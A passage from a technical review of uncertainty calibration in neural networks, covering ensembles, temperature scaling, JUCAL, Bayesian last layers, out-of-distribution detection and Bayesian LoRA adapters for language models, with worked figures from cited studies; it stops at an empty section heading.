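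On the brain scans, ECE fell from 0.0152 to 0.0037, but Zhou and colleagues changed the architecture and the training loss as well as the last layer. The new loss includes a focal term, which can lower confidence without any Bayesian treatment. They give no ECE for the new network before they made its last layer Bayesian, and they rightly describe the result as one for the whole system. The ensemble is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because averaging three networks reduced the ECE to 0.0035 without any Bayesian layer.

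Computation is hard to match because some methods need more of it for training and others for prediction. Farris and colleagues came closest to matching it. Their ensemble took 1.3 hours to train on all the titanium dioxide data, and their variational networks took 1.2 and 0.9 hours. The ensemble made predictions about 20 times faster, because each variational network averaged 20 samples and every sample required extra computation for the forces. These networks had only two hidden layers of 15 units, so the ratios may not hold for large models.

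In the 2019 benchmark, the ensemble needed ten training runs but only ten passes per image, whereas dropout and variational inference used 128 passes. Most of those passes were unnecessary, since the gains levelled off after about five samples. On brain scans, the Bayesian layer added about 20% to training, while the three-network ensemble tripled it. In use, the Bayesian system took about 4.1 seconds per block of scan, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass. Much of that difference looks avoidable, because only the last layer varies between samples, so the earlier layers could run once.

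Random variation between training runs accounts for some of the smaller differences. With all the titanium dioxide data, the calibration errors over five runs were 0.06 ± 0.03 for the radial network and 0.10 ± 0.04 for the ensemble, too close to separate them. With 20% of the data, the errors were 0.05 ± 0.01 and 0.20 ± 0.04, a gap much larger than the variation. The Curie temperature result also holds over ten random splits of the data. The vehicle result is statistically significant across the 45 base stations, each with its own network, so chance in a single training run can't explain it.

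No such check is available for the brain-scan figures, so we can't rank the two methods on a difference between 0.0037 and 0.0035. The quartiles in the 2019 image tables show variation between corruptions, not between training runs, so a gap as small as the one between 0.174 and 0.180 may not be meaningful either.

Even allowing for these objections, the advantage of ensembles is the most consistent result. They had the best NLL in every setting that Farris and colleagues tested and the best Brier scores on the corrupted photographs. In most cases their lead was large enough that recalibrating the other methods seems unlikely to reverse it. Dropout and variational inference sometimes have a lower calibration error, but that depends on the data set, the training target and the measure. For a classifier that will see only familiar data, these comparisons give little reason to choose either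 method over temperature scaling.

### Ensembles need recalibration too

An ensemble's probabilities can be informative even when its overall confidence is too high or too low. As shown earlier, averaging calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. If the members are badly overconfident and make the same mistakes, the ensemble stays overconfident. Bayesian neural networks have the same problem. Even the near-exact posterior in the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues gave somewhat underconfident predictions on CIFAR-10.

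A developer can correct an ensemble before or after averaging. "Calibrate-then-pool" applies a temperature to each member and then averages the probabilities. "Pool-then-calibrate" averages first and applies one temperature to the result:

$$\text{softmax}\big(\log \bar p(x) / T\big),$$

where $\bar p(x)$ contains the averaged probabilities.

In the earlier example, three calibrated two-class networks each had 80% confidence and made independent errors. When they agreed, their average confidence was 80%, but they were right 98.5% of the time. When they split, their average confidence in the majority answer was 60%, but that answer was right 80% of the time. Recalibrating each network separately changes nothing, because each is already calibrated. Applying a temperature of 1/3 after pooling raises the two confidences to 98.5% and 77%, close to the actual accuracies.

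Fitting a shared temperature to the members based on the pooled result would help, but not enough. In a split vote, the average can't exceed two thirds however confident the members become, because one of them always votes the other way. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Rahaman and colleagues that criticised the calibration of ensembles and recommended pooling before calibrating.

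Recalibration could reduce an ensemble's calibration advantage under shift. If the ensemble is underconfident on familiar data, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises its confidence on shifted data as well. Initial underconfidence explained part of the apparent robustness of the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, and the same may be true of some ensembles. Ovadia and colleagues compared a recalibrated single network with an ensemble that had not been recalibrated, so they didn't test this. Recalibration would not remove the ensemble's better accuracy on damaged images.

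### Separate corrections for noise and disagreement

A single temperature also treats all uncertainty in an ensemble alike. An average of 50/50 can come from members that all predict 50/50 (aleatoric uncertainty) or from members that confidently predict different answers (epistemic uncertainty). Heiss and colleagues point out that the amount of disagreement depends on choices such as batch size, weight decay and whether every member is trained on the same data. Developers rarely choose these settings with disagreement in mind, so there is no reason to expect both kinds of uncertainty to be wrong by the same factor.

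Their method, JUCAL, corrects the two separately. Let $f_m(x)$ be the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average logits of all $M$ members. The corrected prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right).$$

$c_1$ is an ordinary temperature applied to every member. $c_2$ stretches the members' disagreement when above 1 and shrinks it when below 1. With $c_2 = 1$, the method reduces to calibrate-then-pool with a shared temperature. The developer fits the two numbers by trying a grid of pairs on held-out data and keeping the pair with the lowest NLL. This requires only the members' stored outputs and no further training.

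Suppose three ensemble members give a familiar input margins of 2, 2 and 2, and an input from a sparsely covered region margins of 3, 2 and 1. Their average confidences are 0.88 and 0.85. If predictions like these are right 95% and 70% of the time respectively, confidence has to rise for the first input and fall for the second. A single temperature applied to the average can't do this, because it moves both confidences in the same direction. With $c_1 = 0.68$ and $c_2 = 3.2$, the margins become about 2.9 for all three members on the first input, and 7.6, 2.9 and −1.8 on the second. The average confidences are then 0.95 and 0.70.

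The best $c_2$ can also be small. In the example with independent errors, $c_2 = 0$ and $c_1 = 1/3$ give exactly 0.985 and 0.80. The members disagree there because each one's logits reflect part of the evidence, and summing the logits combines that evidence correctly.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. They used existing ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models. An automatic procedure had selected the models one at a time for the best validation NLL. Pool-then-calibrate improved the NLL but rarely the other measures. JUCAL reduced the NLL by up to 15% compared with the existing calibration methods, and the average size of the prediction sets needed for a given coverage by up to 20%. On most data sets and measures, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 with pool-then-calibrate, using about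 a tenth of the computation per prediction.

The second parameter doesn't explain all of this improvement. Calibrate-then-pool also gave smaller prediction sets and a better ranking of inputs by uncertainty, because correcting the members before averaging can change which inputs look most uncertain. The main results cover NLL, Brier score and set size but not ECE, so they don't show how much closer confidence came to accuracy. Heiss and colleagues describe the paper as a preliminary version of an ongoing project.

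Small artificial examples illustrate the benefit far from the training data, but the text benchmarks draw their held-out and test examples from the same source. The fitted value of $c_2$ depends on held-out inputs where the members disagree. If there are few such inputs, or they are unlike any the model will receive after a shift, they are a poor basis for choosing how much to scale the disagreement.

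## What do the two kinds of network say about inputs unlike their training data?

A skin-lesion classifier can't be right about a photograph of a shoe, because "shoe" isn't one of its classes. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so it isn't useful for an out-of-distribution input like this. A deployer needs the classifier's confidence to fall below a threshold so that the system sends the photograph to a person.

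Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the network tends to be more confident about the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence, so it can be high even if the network gives every shoe a confidence of 0.8, as long as lesions get higher confidence.

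### Why a ReLU network becomes certain far from its data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ drives such a network's confidence to 1. The proof has three steps:

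1. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as this pattern doesn't change, the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back. The ray $\alpha x$ therefore crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever.
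3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}} \;\to\; 1.$$

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region, which is a very weak condition for a trained network. "Almost any" excludes only the directions in which two classes tie.

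If the margin between two classes in the last region is $0.5\alpha - 1$, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.98 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling with $T = 3$ only delays the rise, and confidence still reaches 0.9999 at $\alpha = 56$.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no real image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't apply to images directly. To test whether the problem still affects images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by growing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, more than 98% of the resulting images on each of four data sets still had a confidence above 95%. Average confidence was lower on smoothed noise images that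 were not produced by searching for high confidence, at 46% for the MNIST network and 83% for the CIFAR-10 network.

### What a Gaussian posterior changes

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a normal distribution over the weights keeps two-class confidence below a limit, even if only the last layer has one. The result follows from MacKay's formula, which gives the averaged probability when the margin has mean $m$ and variance $v$. Far out along a ray, the inputs to the last layer grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The margin's mean is then about $a\alpha$ and its standard deviation about $b\alpha$, so

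$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{a\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \pi b^2\alpha^2/8}}\right) \;\to\; \sigma\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{b}\right) \approx \sigma\!\left(1.6\,\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

The mean and the standard deviation grow together, and confidence approaches a limit that depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A ratio of 1 gives a limit of 0.83, a ratio of 2 gives 0.96 and a ratio of 3 gives 0.99. Confidence is therefore bounded, but a hospital that accepts every answer above 0.95 would still accept inputs with a ratio of 2 or more.

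Far from the training data, each network sampled from the posterior gives a probability near 0 or 1, so their average confidence is about the share of the posterior assigned to networks that predict the chosen class. When the logit's mean equals its standard deviation, that share is 84%, close to the 83% from MacKay's approximation. A deep ensemble's average confidence can instead tend to 1, if all five of its ReLU networks predict the same class as inputs move away from the data in some direction.

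For a last-layer posterior with mean weights $\mu$, the general bound is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If $\mu$ has length 5 and the data determine one direction closely enough to make $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, the bound is indistinguishable from 1. The proof also works for any normal distribution over the weights, whether or not it approximates the posterior. It therefore supports randomness in the weights more than it supports Bayes' rule.

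*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, addresses the remaining overconfidence by adding a random function with mean zero to a trained Bayesian network. The function's variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance from it, so the standard deviation eventually outgrows the mean and confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes. For example, if the mean margin is $\alpha$ and the variance is $\alpha^2 + 0.1\alpha^3$, confidence is 0.75 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.62 at $\alpha = 100$ and 0.54 at $\alpha = 1{,}000$. Without the cubic term, it would settle at 0.83.

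All these results concern inputs with extreme values. A photograph of a shoe has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a lesion, so the theorems don't determine how confident the network will be when it classifies the shoe.

### Detection results on images

Kristiadi and colleagues tested their theory with several Laplace approximations. The table gives the AUROC for images from another data set and for "far noise", which is random noise multiplied by 2,000. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

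| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.896 |
| MNIST | Far noise | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
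| CIFAR-100 | Far noise | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The all-layer version uses the product form of the covariance described earlier. On noise far from the training data, both Laplace methods were usually much better than the ordinary network, but the last-layer version failed on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. In this case the bound was too loose to help. On images from other data sets, the Laplace methods gained at most about three percentage points, and for the CIFAR-10 network, the all-layer method did slightly worse than the ordinary network on SVHN images.

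The researchers chose the prior variance partly to get low confidence on random noise, but fitted the temperature only to familiar data. This gave the Laplace methods an advantage. It can't explain the result on far noise, where a network would become certain at any fixed temperature, but it could explain some of the small gains on other images.

Ordinary training choices can matter more than a Bayesian last layer. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, also a ResNet, had an AUROC of 0.850 against SVHN, compared with 0.958 for the ordinary network in the table. That gap is 18 times the gain from the last-layer Laplace approximation.

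A deterministic network can also be trained directly to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised high confidence on them. Before training on each noise image, they searched for the small pixel changes that would raise the network's confidence most and applied them. This raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against SVHN from 0.850 to 0.981 without increasing its error rate. It did not help against CIFAR-100 photographs, where the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852. The theorem still applied to the new network, although inputs had to be scaled by a median factor of 45, instead of 8, to reach 99.9% confidence.

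Unfamiliar classes from the same collection of images are a harder test. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, trained three kinds of network on five of the ten classes in each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), then tested them on the other five. They measured how much the spread of the predicted probabilities differed between familiar and unfamiliar classes. They concluded that the result favoured Bayesian methods, although they acknowledged that it was not clear cut. Their figures hardly support this conclusion, since Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG each beat the corresponding ordinary network in four of nine comparisons.

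### Mutual information as an epistemic score

Low confidence can mean that an input is unfamiliar or that it is a familiar toss-up. Bayesian networks and ensembles offer a way to separate the two, using the entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. For $J$ sampled networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_J$ and average $\bar p$,

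$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} H(p_j)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as the amount by which knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. If two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one gives "cat" 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but the mutual information is 0.64. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing which examples to label next and deciding when to withhold a prediction.

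One criticism is that mutual information doesn't measure ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a learner who regards every value of a two-class probability as equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance. The mutual information is only 0.19. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 for a learner who has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1. A defender could reply that the second learner would gain more from knowing the true probability, because it would settle the label. That makes mutual information a sensible measure of the possible gain, but not of ignorance.

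*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also challenges the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data removes. It distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only a different kind of data can remove. Uncertainty about the weights on the always-black pixels in MNIST, described earlier, is of the second kind. A high score therefore doesn't imply that collecting more data from the same source will help.

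*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when outcomes are truly ambiguous.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a further problem with small ensembles. Suppose four of five networks assign "cat" a probability of 1 and the fifth assigns it 0.9. The average is 0.98, and the total uncertainty of 0.098 splits into an aleatoric part of 0.065 and an epistemic part of 0.033, even though all the uncertainty arises because one network differs from the other four. No other set of five two-class predictions with the same total uncertainty would give a larger epistemic part. When an ensemble is very confident, the arithmetic of the decomposition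 therefore makes the aleatoric part larger than the epistemic part.

Larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles and dropout networks with 4 to 41 million weights on seven classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST, then tested whether their uncertainty scores could detect the other three. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, but detection improved. The aleatoric score, which is meant to reflect ambiguity, often detected the unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic score did. Adding ensemble members increased the epistemic share and improved detection with both scores.

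*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the split does have a clear meaning. A predictor treats groups of inputs alike, though their true probabilities may differ. If its range of predictions for a group matches the actual range of these probabilities, the epistemic part measures how much they vary within the group. Like ordinary calibration, this condition concerns a population of inputs, so a network that meets it on familiar data may not meet it on unfamiliar data.

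Another option is to measure how much the logits vary before softmax compresses the differences. The projected posterior described earlier gives such a score, which doesn't automatically approach zero when confidence is high.

### Deterministic networks that respond to distance

Certainty far from the data comes from the architecture, so a different architecture can avoid it. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_i$. Far from every example, these terms approach zero, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. But distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things, so later methods measure distance between the features in a deep network's last layers.

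For this to work, the network must not map a shoe and a lesion to the same features. SNGP, introduced in 2020, limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. In a ResNet, a block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If $g$ changes by at most $c < 1$ times the distance between two inputs, the block's output $h$ satisfies

$$(1-c)\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

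so different inputs stay apart. SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training features. It makes a prediction in a single pass, and researchers usually class it as deterministic, but its last layer is Bayesian.

Deep deterministic uncertainty, from 2021, keeps the ordinary softmax layer and restrains the earlier layers in a similar way. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if the input's features have a low density under all these distributions, regardless of the softmax confidence. The density is a separate score, so it doesn't help a deployer who looks only at the confidence.

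The distance guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the network could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. The guarantee is also based on distances between images' pixel values, which may be small for images with different meanings.

Comparisons with Bayesian methods depend on the scores that researchers choose. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) scores an ordinary softmax network by its entropy, but dropout and ensembles by mutual information. Given the results of Christensen and colleagues, this choice may put ensembles at a disadvantage, so researchers should also report total entropy.

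### Evidential networks

An evidential network predicts a distribution over class probabilities in one pass. A well-known version that Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018 outputs the parameters $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, whose mean probability for class $k$ is $\beta_k / \sum_j \beta_j$. The "evidence" for class $k$ is $\beta_k - 1$. Parameters of (8, 4) and (800, 400) both give the first class a mean probability of 0.67, but the second pair represents much more evidence. With no evidence for any class, the network gives all classes equal mean probability.

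The main objection is that training gives the network no reason to learn the right amount of evidence. Labels show how often each class occurs, and a loss averaged over examples contains no count of how many examples there were. Consider a loss that combines the expected NLL with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from the no-evidence distribution. If a share $f_k$ of the labels at some input belongs to class $k$, the loss is lowest at

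$$\beta_k = 1 + \frac{f_k}{\lambda}.$$

The total evidence is $1/\lambda$. Without the penalty, it would grow without limit. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a 70/30 split, the best parameters are (8, 4) whether the network was trained on ten labels or a million. Bayes' rule would give total evidence of ten in the first case and a million in the second. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman published a more general version of this objection in 2022.

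The evidential loss also contains no term for inputs that never appear in training. If the network uses ReLUs, its evidence can grow with distance from the training data, as logits do. Some versions also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the result depends on which examples the developer picks. An evidential score may still rank inputs usefully on a particular test, but its size doesn't show how much data supports a prediction.

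### Unusual patients in medical records

Values in medical records aren't bounded the way pixels are. A wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point can make a value a thousand times too large, which is close to the situation in the ReLU theorem. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this on two American collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III (about 21,000 stays) and eICU (about 38,000). The networks used data from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

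The researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by up to 10,000 and checked whether the networks became less certain. For most methods, including temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble, the AUROC fell as the multiplier grew and ended well below 0.5. Two Bayesian methods, mean-field variational inference and an "anchored" ensemble that pulls its members towards different random weights, did better. But the variational network was poor at its main task. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived with a probability of about 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the other networks, so its uncertainty probably came from failing to fit the data.

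In a more realistic test, Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of training, chosen by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. No method reliably flagged the missing groups, except for newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. Two of the methods that failed, both simple models of the data distribution, had detected the corrupted values.

Some of these failures may be harmless. If women's records overlap with men's and the network predicts equally well for both, there is little to flag. But the networks flagged emergency admissions in MIMIC-III hardly better than chance, and within this group they ranked a patient who died above one who survived with a probability of only 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital that had trained its network on planned admissions would have received worse predictions for emergencies with almost no warning.

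### Which approach leads on which tests?

Which method works best depends on how the inputs differ from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues compared several methods on far noise, meaning images with extreme pixel values. Deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with a Gaussian process that replaces its last layer, was the most dependable. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 on all four data sets, compared with at least 0.84 for the all-layer Laplace approximation. The last-layer Laplace approximation beat both on three data sets but failed on MNIST. However, developers can't add deep kernel learning to a network that is already trained, and it was worse than the ordinary network at separating CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.79. For noise within the normal pixel range, a deterministic network trained on noise separated familiar from unfamiliar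 images almost perfectly.

No Bayesian approximation has a clear lead in detecting photographs of unfamiliar objects. Even the near-exact posterior was only slightly better than an ensemble. The 2026 experiments by Christensen and colleagues support using larger networks and more ensemble members, and scoring inputs by total or aleatoric uncertainty as well as mutual information. In the medical records, simple models of the data distribution were best at recognising records from the other collection, but for most of the patient groups no method worked.

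## Do these findings hold for large pretrained and language models?

These findings mostly hold for large language models. These models also become overconfident when developers train them further on a small data set, and temperature scaling again removes much of the excess confidence. The important exception is that ensembles usually do worse than temperature scaling here, although they did best on corrupted images. Unlike image classifiers, language models can also be overconfident in their wording, stating something false in confident words while their probabilities are spread over many possible answers.

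A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers pretrain it on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. Sampling the whole posterior is infeasible with billions of weights, and even the Llama 3 experiment described earlier sampled only a small part of the weights. Fine-tuning data are also scarce, and most of the tests below use between 160 and about 10,000 examples.

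### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The first kind of confidence is the probability a language model gives to tokens. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual way to use these probabilities for classification. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and apply softmax to the logits of the answer letters alone. If the next token is A with probability 0.45, B with 0.15, C with 0.10, D with 0.05 and something else with 0.25, the confidence in A is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60.

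Confidence in longer answers is harder to score. A common choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55. This score partly measures how predictable the wording is. If a model assigns a high total probability to a fact but splits it among ten phrasings, each phrasing may have a low probability.

The second kind is confidence that the model states in words, such as "I am 90% sure". Users can read it even when a company doesn't release token probabilities. But the model generates the "90" the same way it generates any other text, so the number need not match the token probabilities or the model's accuracy.

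Early results on token probabilities were encouraging. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists an ECE of 0.007 for the pretrained model on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE rose to 0.074 after training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

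The training objectives suggest why. Pretraining minimises the NLL, a proper scoring rule, on far more text than a model can simply memorise. Training for reward has a different optimum. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and a right answer earns one point. A model that chooses A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Its token probability for A therefore rises towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which limits the effect.

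### Putting a posterior on a small adapter

Most Bayesian work on language models leaves the pretrained weights alone and treats only a small set of added weights as uncertain. These usually come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method. For a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA learns two thin matrices and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. With $r = 8$, a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

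Although adapters are much smaller than the model, they can still have far more weights than there are training examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, adapters of rank 8 contain 3.8 million weights. With 640 training examples, that is almost 6,000 weights per example, so the model can easily fit every label and keep raising its confidence. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, note that pretrained models are often reasonably calibrated but tend to become overconfident after this kind of fine-tuning.

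Researchers can apply the Laplace approximation described earlier to an adapter that is already trained. BLoB, a method from 2024, instead uses mean-field variational inference on $A$ during fine-tuning:

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \varepsilon)$$

Here $A_\mu$ and $A_\sigma$ hold the means and standard deviations of the entries of $A$, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Each prediction typically averages over ten sampled adapters.

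ScalaBL reduces the number of uncertain values further by placing a vector $s$ of $r$ random numbers between the two matrices, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. On Qwen2.5-7B, this adds 912 parameters to the ordinary adapter, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million.

### How Bayesian adapters compare with temperature scaling

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, the broadest comparison, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on Qwen3, a later family of Alibaba models, and on its vision-language versions, which take images as well as text. Some of these researchers had also developed ScalaBL. The table gives accuracy, ECE and NLL, in that order, for the 8-billion-weight models, averaged over four runs. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and SLAKE contains yes-or-no questions about radiology images.

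| Method | Winogrande, 640 training examples | Winogrande, 10,234 training examples | SLAKE, 1,681 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 76.0% / 0.227 / 2.614 | 85.9% / 0.053 / 0.362 | 89.2% / 0.100 / 0.980 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0% / 0.126 / 0.583 | 85.9% / 0.058 / 0.369 | 89.2% / 0.032 / 0.270 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 76.0% / 0.198 / 1.803 | 85.2% / 0.052 / 0.358 | 89.3% / 0.082 / 0.716 |
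| Laplace | 76.0% / 0.189 / 0.605 | 85.9% / 0.023 / 0.338 | 89.1% / 0.109 / 0.320 |
| BLoB | 77.1% / 0.108 / 0.613 | 85.0% / 0.035 / 0.356 | 88.6% / 0.049 / 0.276 |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% / 0.125 / 0.648 | 82.5% / 0.023 / 0.390 | 87.7% / 0.037 / 0.265 |

With 640 examples, the ordinary adapter is right 76% of the time, but its NLL of 2.614 is far worse than the 0.693 of a forecaster who answers 50/50 to everything. A few hundred very confident mistakes cause the high NLL. With 10,234 examples, the problem nearly disappears and the methods have similar results.

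Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters help most when data are few. That is clearly right when the alternative is an ordinary adapter. The comparison with temperature scaling on the small Winogrande set is mixed, because BLoB had the better ECE and Brier score but temperature scaling had the better NLL. Temperature scaling also benefited from a validation set of 30,164 labelled examples, 47 times as many as the training set. A developer with that many labels would train on most of them. BLoB and ScalaBL don't need a validation set to correct their confidence, which is an advantage when labels are scarce.

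SLAKE is a fairer test because it has 355 validation examples. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE there, with practically the same NLL as the two variational methods and slightly higher accuracy. The researchers themselves advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

The ensemble's weak results are the biggest difference from the image benchmarks. The ensemble may do poorly because all ten members share the same pretrained weights and overfit the same few examples, so they tend to be confident about the same wrong answers. But with a 14-billion-weight model and 2,558 Winogrande examples, the ensemble had the lowest NLL of all the methods, at 0.360 compared with 0.491 for temperature scaling.

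The Laplace method was unreliable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 8-billion-weight model with a Laplace adapter was 87.9% accurate but had an ECE of 0.429. At that accuracy, an error this large can only be underconfidence, with an average confidence of roughly 45%. The method also needs a lot of memory, and in the ScalaBL experiments it exceeded the 80 gigabytes of a high-end graphics processor on a 32-billion-weight model.

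Many earlier benchmarks were poor tests of these methods. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the pretrained model already answered most questions correctly. In such cases, a Bayesian adapter can improve little except the model's confidence, which can also be corrected with a single temperature parameter.

Lin and colleagues tested adapters under distribution shift by fine-tuning Llama 2, an older model, on elementary science questions and testing it on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. Averaged over the four subjects, the ECE was 0.36 for the ordinary adapter, 0.31 for an ensemble of copies saved during training, 0.19 for BLoB, 0.18 for temperature scaling and 0.17 for Laplace. Their own method, which gives the adapter a more flexible posterior, reached 0.15. Temperature scaling's results varied by around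 five percentage points between runs, so the four methods with the lowest ECE are hard to rank. None of the methods made the model trustworthy on these subjects. With temperature scaling, its average NLL was 1.41, slightly worse than the 1.39 it would get by giving all four options equal probability.

On familiar data, the same researchers' method had the lowest ECE on two of six benchmarks, including the small Winogrande set, where its ECE was 0.049 against 0.128 for temperature scaling. But its NLL there was 0.79 against 0.68, so its probabilities were worse overall. With four samples, predictions took 2.8 times as long as with an ordinary adapter.

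Bayesian adapters had their clearest success in choosing which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled plots, each with four candidate equations, and repeatedly added the ten examples that the model was most uncertain about. For the Bayesian methods, they measured uncertainty by mutual information. All of these methods except Laplace reached a better NLL than the ordinary and temperature-scaled adapters. This task requires knowing where plausible adapters disagree, which a temperature fitted after training can't show.

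### Confidence stated in words

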